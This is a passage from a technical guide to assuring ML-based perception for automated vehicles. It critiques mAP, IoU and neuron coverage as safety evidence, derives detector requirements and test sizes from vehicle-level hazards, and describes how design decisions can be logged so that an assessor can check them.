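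3. The camera's frame rate and the way the vehicle makes decisions determine in how many frames the network has to detect each sign.
4. The vehicle's maximum speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away the sign may be when the vehicle has to know about it.

Hawkins derives three requirements from this analysis. The network must detect stop signs on the planned path within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames. It must rarely report a stop sign where there is none; the wording is ambiguous, but it probably means in fewer than 1 per cent of frames. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

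An assessor can follow this part and dispute each step. But the 95 per cent requirement already averages across signs. If 100 signs each appear in the same number of frames, a network could miss five of them in every frame, find the other 95 in every frame, and still comply. This is realistic because successive frames of the same faded sign look much alike. The requirement would be stronger if it applied to each sign separately.

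Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with a single performance requirement that the mAP for stop signs be at least 0.90. He chooses mAP because it combines recall, precision and accuracy of location. He also warns that anyone who defines such a composite measure must understand how it reflects the three measures, and that the limit must represent an acceptable trade-off between them. Developers must therefore justify the 0.90, which Hawkins tells them to do by calculating distances from the images and showing that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre requirement.

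If every box that fails the score also fails the distance requirement, then the score never rejects an acceptable box. That is useful to know, but the safety argument needs the converse, that every box that fails the distance requirement also fails the score. Without this, the team cannot conclude from a passing score that the position is accurate enough.

A detection can have a high IoU and still fail the position requirement. Suppose a stop sign 0.75 metres across is 50 metres away, and the camera again has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The sign is then 15 pixels wide in the image. If the network returns a box of 14 by 14 pixels inside the true box of 15 by 15, the IoU is 196/225, or 0.87, which would count as a correct detection on most benchmarks. A component that works out distance from apparent size would place the sign at 53.6 metres, an error of 3.6 metres, which is three times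 what the requirement allows. A map or another sensor might correct the error, but the evidence for the position would then have to come from that source.

Proving the converse would still not be enough, since it concerns individual boxes and only one of the three requirements, whereas mAP is an average. With a single class, mAP is simply average precision, and for each requirement there is a detector that reaches 0.90 and violates it:

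- Missed signs: the detector finds the sign in 90 of 100 frames and makes no false detections. Its average precision is 0.90, but the requirement is 95 per cent of frames.
- False detections: the detector finds the sign in all 100 frames and also makes 1,000 false detections, all with lower confidence than the correct ones. Its average precision is 1, because the false detections come after it has already reached full recall. If the vehicle accepts detections of such low confidence, it receives all 1,000.
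- Position: the detector makes the 14-pixel error on every sign at 50 metres. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, its average precision can still be 1.

An mAP of 0.90 does guarantee a recall of at least 0.90 when the team accepts even the detector's least confident detections, because precision can't exceed 1 and so average precision can't exceed that recall. Raising the mAP limit to 0.95 would therefore guarantee the required 95 per cent recall on the test images, but possibly with many false detections. The test set would also have to be limited to signs within 80 metres and on the planned path, because good results on other signs can hide poor results on these.

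Some of Hawkins's later steps reduce the problem. When several networks pass, he has the developers choose between them by considering how a missed sign and a false detection would each affect the vehicle. He also describes the example as a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat. But the final verification uses mAP again. The chosen network keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. This result is meant to support the claim that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but nobody has shown that an mAP of 0.9 represents a driver's performance.

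The team can fix this by keeping the three requirements separate and testing each on the frames to which it applies, at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use. It can still use mAP to compare candidate networks during development, where a wrong ranking wastes time but isn't used to support a safety claim.

### Neuron coverage

Some researchers have tried to score the tests instead of the detector by adapting code coverage. A neuron is a computing unit in the network, and its output for a given image is its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. If the highest activations of four neurons across the test images are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, coverage is 75 per cent with a threshold of 0.25 and 25 per cent with a threshold of 0.75.

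The analogy with code is weak because a neuron, unlike a branch of a program, usually has no stated purpose, so an inactive neuron doesn't show what the testers forgot. Cheng and colleagues object that neuron coverage and similar criteria lack a concrete connection to the usual attributes of dependable systems. In 2021, a team had no practical experience or research with which to justify a particular level of neuron coverage as sufficient for its application.

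Later experiments have made such a level look harder to find. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) studied a network that detects people in crowds, as part of the KI Absicherung project. On the same ordinary test images, its neuron coverage was 64.81, 56.44 or 2.55 per cent with the activation threshold set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 respectively. A figure of "65 per cent" in a safety case would mean very little without the threshold, and no safety requirement determines which threshold to use.

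Their results also show that artificially corrupted images exposed far more errors while activating almost the same share of neurons. The detector's average score fell by about two fifths on these images, from 43.45 to 25.32 per cent, while neuron coverage at the lowest threshold fell only from 64.81 to 63.66 per cent.

The main experiment tested whether coverage helps developers find useful training images. Pavlitskaya and colleagues altered images, for example in brightness or sharpness, and collected those on which the detector's performance dropped sharply. In some runs, they kept an altered image only if it also increased coverage. They then retrained the network with these images. On ordinary images, mAP improved by an average of 26.3 per cent with the coverage condition and 25.9 per cent without it. On images altered deliberately to deceive the network, it improved by 60.3 per cent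 with the condition and 63.5 per cent without it. They retrained only two networks without the condition for each type of alteration, so these small differences mean little, but the results give no reason to add the condition.

Results for other networks are mostly similar. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, had already found that improving coverage does not help make a network more robust. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 19 empirical studies and judged the evidence linking coverage to qualities such as robustness and fairness generally discouraging.

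As an exception, Guo and colleagues cite work in which surprise coverage, a measure based on how far a test image's activations differ from those seen in training, did rise with the number of errors found. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that coverage-driven methods uncover defects less effectively than methods that use the network's gradients, the rates at which its loss changes with the input. But retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had found, so the two approaches may expose different weaknesses.

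Newer criteria try to avoid the arbitrary threshold, but this creates another difficulty. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, a prominent criterion from 2023 that measures how widely activations spread and vary together. For a single neuron, coverage is the variance of its activations. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 give a coverage of 100. Adding two more tests, at +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

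The designers of Neural Coverage proposed counting a test only if it raises the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the larger activations come first and 62.5 if the smaller ones do. In experiments with real networks, Kim and colleagues found that reordering the same images changed the result by up to 10.42 per cent. The measure also has no upper limit, so a team can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing.

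Kim and colleagues still think such measures are useful for guiding programs that generate new tests. For the braking car, such a program could use coverage to search for street scenes that the existing tests neglected. Any pedestrians the detector missed in those scenes would be evidence, regardless of the coverage figure.

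## Deriving a performance measure from a safety requirement

A team that starts from IoU or mAP has to argue afterwards that a good score means a safe detector. It can also work in the opposite direction, from the accident it wants to prevent down to a quantity it can measure. As *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* points out, ISO 21448 and AMLAS give only high-level guidance and leave the details to each project. For the braking car, the steps might go like this:

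1. Hazard: the car does not brake for a person in its path.
2. Vehicle-level requirement: at speeds up to 50 km/h, the car stops short of the pedestrian in all but 1 in 100,000 of the encounters in which it has room to stop.
3. Contract for the detector: provided that the camera, tracker and brakes work as specified, the detector finds the pedestrian in at least three of the last ten images from which the car can still stop.
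4. Critical cases: pedestrians whom the car could hit if the detector missed them.
5. Measure: the share of encounters with critical pedestrians in which the detector breaks the contract.
6. Threshold: 1 in 10,000, because a radar sensor catches nine tenths of the people the camera misses.
7. Test size: about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss.

An encounter is the car's whole approach to one pedestrian, however many images the camera takes. Each step relies on the ones before it, so an assessor who doubts the threshold can trace it back to the radar figure and ask for the evidence behind it.

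### Writing the contract

A contract lists what a component guarantees and what it may assume about its surroundings. Burton (2019) describes a safety argument that specifies a learned model in this way. "Detect pedestrians in the road" is too vague for a contract because it doesn't define who counts as a pedestrian, how far away they may be or how much of them may be hidden. A usable version for the braking car has two parts:

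- Assumptions: the car drives at no more than 50 km/h within its operating domain. The camera delivers 20 usable images per second. The tracker accepts a pedestrian after three detections, and the car begins to brake at 6 m/s² within half a second of the last of the ten images.
- Guarantees: the detector finds each critical pedestrian in at least three of those ten images and places them within 50 centimetres of their true position. It also stays below an agreed rate of false alarms.

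Every assumption becomes a claim that somebody else has to support. The brake engineers, for example, have to show that the car can brake at 6 m/s² on the roads in the operating domain.

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) at the University of York and Bosch derive performance requirements for a pedestrian detector from a vehicle-level safety requirement. The car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The operating domain is UK roads in daylight, and they assume that people cross only at the crossing. At 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must therefore identify everyone on it or within a metre of it. It must not miss anyone in more than one frame in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. It must also place each person within 50 centimetres of their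 true position.

Testers measure positions against the labels, so the position requirement leads to a requirement on the labels. Annotators must draw each box around the whole pedestrian and make it no more than 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension.

Gauerhof and colleagues' figure of 50 metres is twice the stopping distance that their assumptions give. They assume a speed of 60 km/h and braking that takes off about 20 km/h each second, so the car stops in three seconds. Its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, so it needs 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in three seconds if it didn't slow down. The extra 25 metres would allow for a delay of 1.5 seconds before braking, but they don't give that as the reason. A pedestrian also looks half as tall at 50 metres as at 25 and is harder to detect, so the longer distance isn't simply a safer choice.

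They then trained a detector on JAAD, a public set of driving videos, but could not check the main requirements because most pedestrians in the images were too close to the car to test detection at 50 metres and the team could not count misses across successive frames. They reported the log-average miss rate instead. This benchmark measure is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine detector settings, which produce between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image. It was 29.03 per cent for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 46.78 per cent for unobstructed pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall. An adult 1.7 metres tall would fall below that 50-pixel minimum at 50 metres, measuring only 34 pixels with the camera from the earlier examples, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A sound derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that the team has the data to test the result.

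### The critical zone

The team needs to know where a pedestrian has to be for a miss to matter. At 50 km/h, the braking car covers 13.9 metres per second:

distance during the delay = 13.9 × 0.5 = 6.9 metres

braking distance = 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 16.1 metres

stopping distance = 23 metres

The ten images in the contract cover the half second in which the car's distance from the pedestrian falls from 30 to 23 metres. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 31 metres, and the detector has to find people earlier.

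The critical zone also has a width. A car that has failed to detect someone 23 metres ahead and keeps its speed reaches them in 1.7 seconds. In that time, a person walking towards the road at 1.5 m/s covers 2.5 metres, and a child running at 3 m/s covers 5 metres. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the walker is in the critical zone up to about 3.4 metres from the centre of the car's path, and the child up to about 5.9 metres. At a distance of 10 metres, the walker's limit is 2 metres. The zone is therefore a wedge that widens with distance from the car, and its size also depends on how the pedestrian is moving.

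The contract doesn't cover a child who first becomes visible 15 metres ahead, because the car no longer has room to stop. Detection still matters because braking after the same half-second delay would reduce the speed of impact from 50 to about 35 km/h. The team needs a second guarantee for such cases, for instance that the detector finds a person within three frames of their becoming visible. It also has to score these cases separately.

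### Linking crashes to frames

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, provide a general argument that connects a permissible crash rate with the errors of a perception component. They start with the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash caused by a perception error. They divide this risk among hazardous situations, such as a stopped car ahead or a left turn across traffic, and reserve a share for situations that nobody has listed. The upper limits for all of these must add up to no more than the total, so a team can treat the total as a budget. For each situation, the argument multiplies three probabilities:

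risk = P(situation) × P(dangerous series of errors, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

The team also has to show that no other series of errors would cause a crash in that situation. It then splits the middle term into separate terms for conditions that affect perception but not driving, such as glare or crowding, and weights each term by how often its condition occurs. The lowest level is an error rate for single frames, which testers can measure.

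The worked example uses PointPillars, a network that detects objects in laser scanner data, and KITTI, a public dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe. A vehicle approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h, and its scanner delivers ten frames per second. The tracker loses an object only after nine consecutive misses. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find that a braking interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a crash in the worst case. A crash is therefore possible only if the network misses the stopped car in at least 14 frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.

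On frames with a car ahead, the network missed it in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary scenes and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, the argument uses upper limits of 6.7 and 11.0 per cent. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is then at most 0.0000115 in ordinary scenes and 0.00206 in crowded ones. Weighting these two figures by how often each type of scene occurs gives about 1 in 10,000. Assuming that the car meets this situation every 500 metres, or once in about 450 frames, gives a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

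Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of this bound because the sample of them is small, even though the network did slightly better in them. If 1,479 crowded frames had shown the same 4.5 per cent, the final bound would have been roughly nine times lower. The team should therefore collect more crowded scenes before it tries to improve the network.

At ten frames per second, the final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame allows one crash in about 126 hours of driving, or 5,000 kilometres. This is too high to show that the car is safe. The true rate may be far lower, because the bound rests on several deliberately cautious assumptions, for example that 14 misses always cause a crash.

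When developers retrain the network, they have to measure the frame-level rates again, but the structure of the argument stays the same. As printed, the formula for these rates counts frames without the dangerous error, whereas the reported results are error rates.

### Measures with safety built in

Some researchers have built safety considerations into a general measure instead of deriving a separate error rate for each situation. Distance is the simplest to include. In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021) found in a driving simulator that IoU fell roughly linearly as pedestrians got farther away, and they proposed a relevance measure that accounts for distance. But distance alone doesn't determine relevance, because a person 15 metres away may be walking towards the road or away from it.

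Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, include motion and likely injury as well. For each frame, they predict where the objects and the car will be over 1.1 times the car's braking time. A missed object is critical if it comes closer than the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for driving. Their score starts from the mean of two figures. One is accuracy, which falls with each miss and false positive. The other is the average IoU of the matched objects, with a stricter assessment of those nearby. They multiply the result by a factor for the worst collision that a miss could cause:

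- 0.9 if it would have almost no effect
- 0.75 if it could cause minor injuries
- 0.5 if it could cause serious injuries
- 0 if it would probably be fatal

A further factor lowers the score when detection takes too long. Volk and colleagues increased the speeds in one KITTI scene to create a potential collision. A detector found five of the nine objects with no false positives, so its precision was 100 per cent. However, the safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist in the critical zone.

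The score can also change which network looks better. Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP on KITTI than YOLOv3, 0.64 against 0.51, but a slightly lower safety score, 0.46 against 0.48. The work dates from 2020, so both networks are now old. On a simulated country road with two objects, a third network had a recall of only 0.14 but a safety score of 0.79. Its safety score was high because the object that it and the other networks hardly ever detected was too far away to matter.

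The score has two weaknesses as evidence for a safety claim. First, a team can't read a failure rate from it. Suppose a detector finds 19 of 20 objects with an average IoU of 0.95 and misses one whose collision could cause serious injuries. Without other deductions, the score is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.48. On the published scale, this is "good, low probability of minor injuries". The factors come from dividing the range from 0 to 1 into steps, so they aren't based on how often such injuries occur. Second, averaging the score over a recording can hide a critical miss, since a single fatal miss in 100 frames lowers the average by at most 0.01. The score is useful for comparing detectors and finding dangerous frames, but the safety case should report the critical misses themselves. *EPSM* (2025) presents a newer score that combines errors in detecting objects and lanes, and a team would have to check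 it for the same weaknesses.

The remaining accuracy rate and remaining error rate take the network's confidence into account instead of the situation on the road. The first is the share of all cases in which the network is confident and right, and the second is the share in which it is confident and wrong. Suppose the network judges 1,000 image regions. It is confident and right about 940, confident and wrong about 10, and unsure about 50. The remaining accuracy rate is then 94 per cent and the remaining error rate is 1 per cent. The 50 regions it is unsure about go to another component, such as the radar.

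These rates suit a contract because they separate errors that the rest of the car has a chance to catch from errors that it doesn't. They are harder to apply to a detector than to an image classifier, because a detector that misses a pedestrian usually returns no box, so the car has no low confidence score to act on. The team has to count each pedestrian missed this way as a confident error. It also has to count only errors on critical pedestrians, because otherwise all 10 errors could involve people in the road.

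### Error categories for pedestrian detection

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by their likely importance to the car. The work was part of KI Absicherung and first appeared at a workshop in 2022. It uses the validation images of CityPersons, a public dataset of street scenes. The usual benchmark on these images is the log-average miss rate for the "reasonable" subset, which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible. This subset can exclude a partly hidden person directly in front of the car and include a distant one on the pavement.

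The new categories rely on existing annotations that assign each pixel to a person, a car, a tree and so on:

- Foreground: 348 clearly visible pedestrians, at least 190 pixels tall.
- Background: 1,269 clearly visible pedestrians who are smaller than that.
- Environmental occlusion: 364 pedestrians partly hidden by objects such as cars or signs.
- Crowd occlusion: 438 pedestrians partly hidden by other people.
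- Ambiguous occlusion: 130 pedestrians hidden by both.

The limit is 190 pixels because a person 1.7 metres tall is about that high in the image at the stopping distance of 22 metres. This distance assumes a speed of 30 km/h, a processing time of 0.4 seconds and a slippery road.

False positives fall into three categories. A scale error is centred on a real pedestrian but has the wrong size, and a localisation error overlaps a pedestrian too little to match. A ghost detection is not centred on a pedestrian and does not overlap one. Feifel and colleagues consider ghost detections the most disruptive kind for an automated vehicle. Their main safety-oriented measure is the average foreground miss rate over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 ghost detections per image.

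They trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four designs. The designs differ in the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The table gives each design's mean, with the 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets. A lower mean is better.

| Feature extraction | Standard log-average miss rate, % | Foreground miss rate averaged over ghost-detection settings, % |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 (9.0–9.2) | 1.6 (1.2–2.0) |
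| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 (10.1–10.8) | 2.8 (2.5–3.1) |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 (10.7–11.3) | 2.2 (1.9–2.4) |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 (11.2–12.1) | 1.9 (1.2–2.5) |

BGC-HRNet-w32 ranks first on both measures. MDLA-UP-34 drops from second on the standard measure to last on the measure for nearby people, while FPN-ResNet-50 rises from last to second, with a confidence interval that contains all of BGC-HRNet-w32's. A team that used the standard measure to keep only the two best designs would have kept the one that did worst on nearby people. The standard ranking matches the ranking for the background, which has more than three times as many people as the foreground.

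To use a detector, a team has to choose one confidence threshold instead of averaging over nine settings. Feifel and colleagues look for the highest threshold at which a detector reaches its lowest foreground miss rate. Of the 44 detectors, 37 could detect everyone in the foreground, and the other seven missed at most one person in 348 (0.29 per cent). At these thresholds, however, every detector also produced at least 0.48 ghost detections per image, which would be almost ten per second in the braking car. A tracker could remove those that don't recur in the next frames, but the team would have to show that it doesn't also remove real pedestrians.

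The foreground is a poor substitute for the critical zone. A child stepping out from behind a parked car counts as environmental occlusion, however close the approaching car is. Because height in pixels stands in for distance, a clearly visible child 1.1 metres tall belongs to the foreground only within about 14 metres. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 45 metres, which would lower the height limit from 190 to about 93 pixels and move many people out of the background. The categories also ignore motion. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, argues that a detector must find a pedestrian crossing in front of the car more accurately than a person on a distant bench. Applying this principle to the braking car requires distances and directions of movement as well as image heights.

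### From frames to encounters

All of these measures score single frames, whereas the contract concerns whole encounters. The conversion depends almost entirely on how errors in successive frames are related. Suppose the detector misses critical pedestrians in 5 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in all ten frames is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001, or about 1 in 10 trillion

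The tracker in the contract needs three detections, so eight misses in ten frames are enough to break the contract. That raises the chance of a breach to about 1 in 600 million if the misses are independent, which is still negligible. But with the same frame-level miss rate, the chance is 5 per cent if the misses coincide completely, so that the detector finds a person either in all ten frames or in none.

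Real errors lie somewhere in between, and a small group of difficult pedestrians is enough to make the first calculation useless. Suppose the detector never finds 1 per cent of pedestrians, perhaps because they wear dark coats at dusk, and misses the rest independently in 4 per cent of frames. The overall miss rate per frame is still about 5 per cent, but the detector breaks the contract in 1 encounter in 100, because more frames do not help it find that 1 per cent.

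Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but expect that a network that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. For ordinary scenes in their example, complete dependence would raise the chance of a dangerous series of misses from 0.0000115 to 0.067, a factor of almost 6,000. They suggest using different formulas for different causes, since rain may disturb each frame separately, while a poorly reflecting car body affects every frame.

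A more direct solution is to score encounters. The team records complete approaches, applies the three-in-ten rule to each and counts one result per pedestrian. Even with 1,000 encounters, the team should see about ten failures if 1 per cent of pedestrians are invisible to the detector, but none if independence holds. Seeing no failures would not prove independence, however, because the difficult group might make up 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, and 1,000 encounters would probably include none of them.

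### The threshold and the size of the test

The threshold depends on the vehicle-level requirement and on whatever else in the car can prevent the accident. The braking car is allowed to fail in 1 in 100,000 encounters. If the radar catches 90 per cent of the pedestrians the camera misses, the detector can miss at most 1 in 10,000. But the 90 per cent must hold for the pedestrians the camera misses, not just for pedestrians in general. A small child may be difficult for both sensors to detect, and if the radar catches only half of the camera's misses, the detector can miss at most 1 in 50,000. For this reason, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, regard dividing a reliability target between such channels as an open problem.

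The test size follows from the same reasoning as the 9,206 cases in the earlier example. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, 95 per cent confidence and no misses, the number of encounters *n* must satisfy

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 29,956

Dividing 3 by the permitted miss rate gives the approximate number of encounters needed without a miss. For a rate of 1 in 50,000, that is 150,000 encounters. By the same approximation, if a network detected all 348 foreground pedestrians in CityPersons, the upper limit on its miss rate would still be almost 0.9 per cent, far above 1 in 50,000.

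To allow for one miss and still pass, the team has to plan for about 47,400 encounters, or about 63,000 to allow for two. It must fix the number beforehand, because if it keeps adding encounters after each miss until it passes, it no longer has 95 per cent confidence.

If each staged encounter takes five minutes, 30,000 encounters take 2,500 hours. Requiring the detector to meet the limit separately in daylight, at dusk and at night triples the number of encounters. Repeating 300 encounters with each of 100 actors would give 30,000, but results for one actor on one test track are so similar that they may provide little more evidence than 100 cases. Simulation can provide more variety, but the team then has to show that the detector fails as often in simulated images as in real ones.

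Evidence from development can sometimes reduce the number of tests needed. Zhao and colleagues propose that an assessor use evidence from design, training and verification to form a limited prior judgement, such as 80 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The calculation assumes the least favourable distribution of miss rates consistent with this judgement and updates it with the test results. For the braking car, about 17,300 encounters without a miss would then give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. With only 50 per cent prior confidence, the car would need about 32,700 encounters, more than if the assessor used no prior at all. Design rationale and training measures can reduce the number of tests by thousands, but only if the assessor can justify the 80 per cent, and there is no accepted method for deriving such a percentage from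 a record of design decisions.

### What the calculation still assumes

The calculation holds only for encounters like those in the test. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 20,000 critical pedestrians by day and 1 in 2,000 at dusk. If 10 per cent of the test encounters take place at dusk, the overall rate is 0.95 in 10,000, just within the limit. If 25 per cent of encounters on the road take place at dusk, the rate is 1.6 in 10,000 and the same detector fails the requirement. The team therefore needs evidence of how often each condition occurs where the car will be driven, and has to check it again when customers start using the car elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues likewise assume independent trials and a constant pattern of use, and identify changes in use as a major challenge for any argument based on field tests.

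The derivation also relies on an assumption about how fast pedestrians are likely to move, which affects the width of the critical zone. The test results rely on annotators having labelled everyone in the images, because missed people can be counted only if they have labels. The top-level target of 1 in 100,000, like any such target, comes from outside the network.

The behaviour of the tracker and planner affects every step from the contract down. If the planner waited another 0.3 seconds to confirm a pedestrian before braking, the stopping distance would grow by 4 metres, and people outside the tested zone would become critical. A change in the tracker can matter even more. If the tracker in the stopped-car example lost an object after four missed frames instead of nine, nine misses during the approach would be enough for a crash in the worst case. Under the same assumptions, the probability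 of enough misses for such a crash in ordinary scenes would rise from about 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 100. The network's miss rate per frame would be the same, so a manufacturer that updates the tracker or planner has to repeat the derivation even if the detector is unchanged.

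## Recording design decisions so that an assessor can check them

A limit such as 1 miss in 10,000 encounters sets how good the detector must be, but not how to build it. Two teams could aim for the same figure with different networks, images and training settings. An assessor can't read the resulting weights, so a team's recorded reasons are often the only way to learn why it expected its choices to work, but even a long and tidy record may contain nothing the assessor can check.

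### Decisions that need a reason

A decision needs a recorded rationale if a different choice could make the detector miss a critical pedestrian or make the car brake when nobody is there. For the braking car, at least the decisions in this table need one.

| Decision | Example | How it could contribute to a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Input resolution, number of layers | A distant child shrinks to too few pixels. |
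| Output format | Boxes around whole people or only their visible parts | The car misjudges the distance of a half-hidden man. |
| Data sources | Recordings made in cities in summer | The network has seen few people in heavy coats. |
| Labelling rules | Annotators skip anyone under 30 pixels tall | The network learns to ignore small figures. |
| Starting weights | Weights from an earlier project | The network inherits a weakness from images that the team has never seen. |
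| Hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training | Step size, number of passes through the data | Training ends before the network has learned rare poses. |
| Model selection | One of 20 trained networks goes into the car | The network with the best average is worse than others at dusk. |
| Compression | Each weight takes up 8 bits instead of 32 | The confidence score for a faint figure drops below the threshold. |

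Training software can save the hyperparameters automatically, but not the reasons for choosing them. The labelling rules may exist only in a contractor's manual, and another department may compress the network months after training. A log of only the training runs will leave out both the rules and the compression.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS require

Hawkins summarises ISO/PAS 8800 as requiring a team to justify its choice of technology and argue that its measures are effective. The team can justify the technology before training, for example by calculating how many pixels a distant child covers. It can argue effectiveness only once it has results, and the argument must cover the measures together, because two that help separately may interfere with each other.

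Developers must also identify differences between the development environment and the computer in the car, and evaluate how these could affect the safety requirements. They must trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement on the network, and analyse how gaps in the dataset could lead to a violation.

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, sets out how to produce such records. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a GSN template with the documents it has just produced, so it builds the safety case as it develops the network. The team records decisions about images in a data generation log and decisions about training in the model development log.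 It also records its deployment assumptions, such as which processor and software library the vehicle will use.

The template for the training stage looks like this in outline:

- Top claim: the development of the model is sufficient.
  - The selected model meets the safety requirements on the internal test data. Evidence: the test results.
  - The development approach is sufficient.
    - The type of model is appropriate. Evidence: the development log.
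    - The model's parameters are appropriate. Evidence: the development log.
    - The development process is appropriate. Evidence: the development log.

The last three claims can easily become circular. If an entry reads "we chose this network because it suits the task", citing that entry does not support the claim that the network suits the task. An entry is evidence only if it contains a measurement, or a reason that an assessor can compare with something outside the log.

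The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to document and justify all key decisions in training, including the choice of software platform, and to record how these affect performance or robustness. Its sample entries don't fully meet this requirement. One explains that training ended once the loss had stayed within a small margin for ten iterations, to avoid overfitting (fitting the training images so closely that performance on new ones suffers), but it doesn't report the effect of stopping then. Another describes a penalty on the number of neurons, added to "ensure" the simplest model that meets the requirements. A penalty makes a smaller network more likely, but it can't ensure that no simpler one would do. The University of York's *2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process* adds a performance deficit report, which describes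 the trained network's shortcomings so that the people who manage the data can act on them.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* includes the development log of a complete, though simulated, pedestrian detector. Its best entry is about the confidence threshold. The developers wanted no more than 0.001 false positives per image, measured this on 27,843 validation images, and set the threshold at 0.448. An assessor with the same network and images can repeat the calculation and should find about 28 false positives. The developers also recorded that they trained the network for ten passes through the data and without pre-trained weights, but they gave no reasons. Both decisions may have been sensible, but an assessor can't tell from the log whether 20 passes would have found more pedestrians.

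### An entry that an assessor can check

Seven fields are enough for most decisions. This is how the braking car's team might fill them in for the input resolution.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Give the network camera images at full resolution. |
| Requirement served | The detector finds each critical pedestrian in at least three of the last ten images from which the car can still stop, at distances of 30 to 23 metres. |
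| Alternatives | (a) Halve the resolution, which more than halves the processing time. (b) Use only the central half of the image. The team rejected (b) without a test because part of the critical zone lies outside it on sharp bends. |
| Expected effect | A child 1.1 metres tall at 30 metres is 37 pixels high at full resolution and 18 at half, so full resolution should reduce failures with children. |
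| Test | Train three networks at each resolution and run all six on the same 400 recorded encounters with children. Choose half resolution unless it raises the share of failed encounters by more than 1 percentage point. |
| Result | Full resolution: 6, 7 and 9 failures, at 41 milliseconds per image. Half resolution: 22, 25 and 27 failures, at 18 milliseconds. The limit is 50 milliseconds. |
| Lapses if | The camera, lens or processor changes, the car may exceed 50 km/h, the operating domain includes roads where it brakes at less than 6 m/s², or the tracker no longer needs three detections. |

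An assessor can check the pixel heights with a calculator, rerun the six networks, and ask why the team accepted an extra percentage point of failures. Full resolution reduces the average failure rate from 6.2 to 1.8 per cent, which is a good reason to choose it. But 1.8 per cent is still about 180 times the permitted rate, so the team needs other evidence to claim that the finished detector meets its limit.

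The "requirement served" field is often the hardest to fill in, because a requirement such as "detect pedestrians" is so broad that almost any decision serves it. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, recommend dividing the operating domain into many small, precisely described parts and setting a requirement for each. The record of a decision to buy more training images could then cite the requirement for "partly hidden children at dusk on unlit roads", and a test could show whether the images improved detection in those conditions. They claim only that dividing the domain this way narrows the gap between the requirements and the network's weights.

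None of AMLAS's sample log entries includes the conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. Without those conditions, a team that replaces a camera two years later has to reread the whole log to find out which reasons are still valid.

### Four types of reason in the traffic sign example

The traffic sign example from BSI is useful here because Hawkins gives a reason for nearly every choice. Some of these reasons would help an assessor much more than others.

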